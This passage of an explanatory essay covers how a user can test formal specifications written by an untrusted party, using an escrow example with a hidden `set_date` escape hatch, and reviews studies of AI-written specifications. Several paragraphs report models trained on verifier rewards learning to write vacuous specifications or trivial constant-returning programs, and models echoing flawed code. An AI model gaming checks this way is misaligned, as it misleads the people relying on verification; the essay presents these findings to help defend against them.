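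Bob knows what he is afraid of, and he can state the full claim about his money in one line, whereas nobody could state everything that Wi-Fi users want so briefly. He only has to notice that Alice's claim is about `withdraw` when it should be about the balance, which he can do without finding `set_date` in the code. A specification of what counts as a breach would be much harder for him to check.

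### How Bob can test a specification

As with proof-carrying code, Bob's best protection is to write the specification himself before he sees the program, so that Alice can't tailor it to allow her escape hatch. But Bob can still forget a property, as Certora's specialists did.

Bob can also test a specification by damaging the program and checking that the proof fails, which is called mutation testing. If he changes the 30 in `withdraw` to 2, the narrow claim becomes false and its proof fails. If he instead adds a function that pays Alice on day 2, the proof of the full claim fails, but the narrow claim can still be proved. This shows him the gap in the narrow claim even if he doesn't understand what `set_date` does.

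Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes random changes of this kind. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet after an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on the function. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) introduces a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny code and tests it on 794 real programs. A manual check of some of the undetected changes found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code.

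Someone has to do that manual check because many undetected changes are harmless, such as a different log message. Alice could hide a harmful one by adding a lot of code that the specification doesn't mention. A failed proof is also ambiguous, since the verifier may have stopped before proving a true statement. *DafnyCert* (2026) tries to distinguish weak specifications from strong ones that the verifier can't finish proving.

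To test for vacuity, Bob can keep Alice's assumptions, replace her conclusion with "false" and try to prove it. If he succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If he fails, he may just have missed the contradiction, so it is better to ask Alice for a complete example run that satisfies every assumption. This request would have exposed the flaw in the SLTI theorem but not the one in the JALR theorem, because many ordinary inputs satisfy the JALR theorem's assumption. Bob therefore also needs examples of the awkward cases, and he should reject any assumption about how Alice will behave, because she can break it at any time.

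Finally, he can have someone review the specification without the code. Alex Hicks found the SLTI error this way. He had an AI agent list every theorem about SP1 with its assumptions, and judge whether each was reasonable under the processor standard. The theorems depended on four unproved axioms and a long list of assumptions about the machine. Reviewing a specification is usually far less work than reviewing a program, but the reviewer also has to read the definitions. If Alice defines `received_by_Bob` to include payments to an address she controls, the full claim is worthless.

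### Specifications written by AI models

Bob may not know any formal language, so he might ask an AI model to translate his requirement. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. The strongest model wrote a correct specification 16 per cent of the time, and 26 per cent when it was also given the names to use. Models with openly available weights reached 1 per cent at most. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so Bob can't assume a specification is correct because it loads without errors.

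In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 open models passed an automatic check in 8.6 per cent of attempts with one prompting method. The other three methods scored zero, but only because of set-up errors such as missing files. Newer models may do much better than either study found, and writing one formula about an escrow is probably easier than describing a whole system.

Training can also teach models to write empty specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that a model rewarded for specifications that pass the verifier may learn to write "ensures true", which promises nothing, or "requires false", which no call can satisfy. *SpecRL*'s training procedure gives both a score of zero. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained to write code for given specifications satisfied the weak ones with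 programs that always returned the same value. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a set of machine-made verification tasks contained conditions that were always true. Filtering left 67 good tasks.

A model that sees Alice's code may write a specification of what the code does instead of what Bob asked for. It could turn `set_date` into a rule that Alice may correct the date, and the program would then meet its specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studies this risk by giving models a requirement and a program that may be wrong. Bob can avoid the risk by showing the model only his requirement.

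Specifications written by AI can still help find faults. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that wrote specifications for 48 existing programs and found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. But 99.1 per cent of the invariants it wrote were safety properties, so Bob should ask for a separate guarantee that he gets paid.

Bob can check whether a formula matches his requirement by having it translated back into plain English. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) proposes that one model do this without seeing the requirement, and that a second model judge whether the two mean the same. Alice's narrow claim would come back as "if the stored date is below 30, `withdraw` fails", and Bob could see that he had asked for something else. This works only if his requirement was complete. If he had written "Alice can't withdraw before day 30", the narrow claim might pass as a faithful translation.
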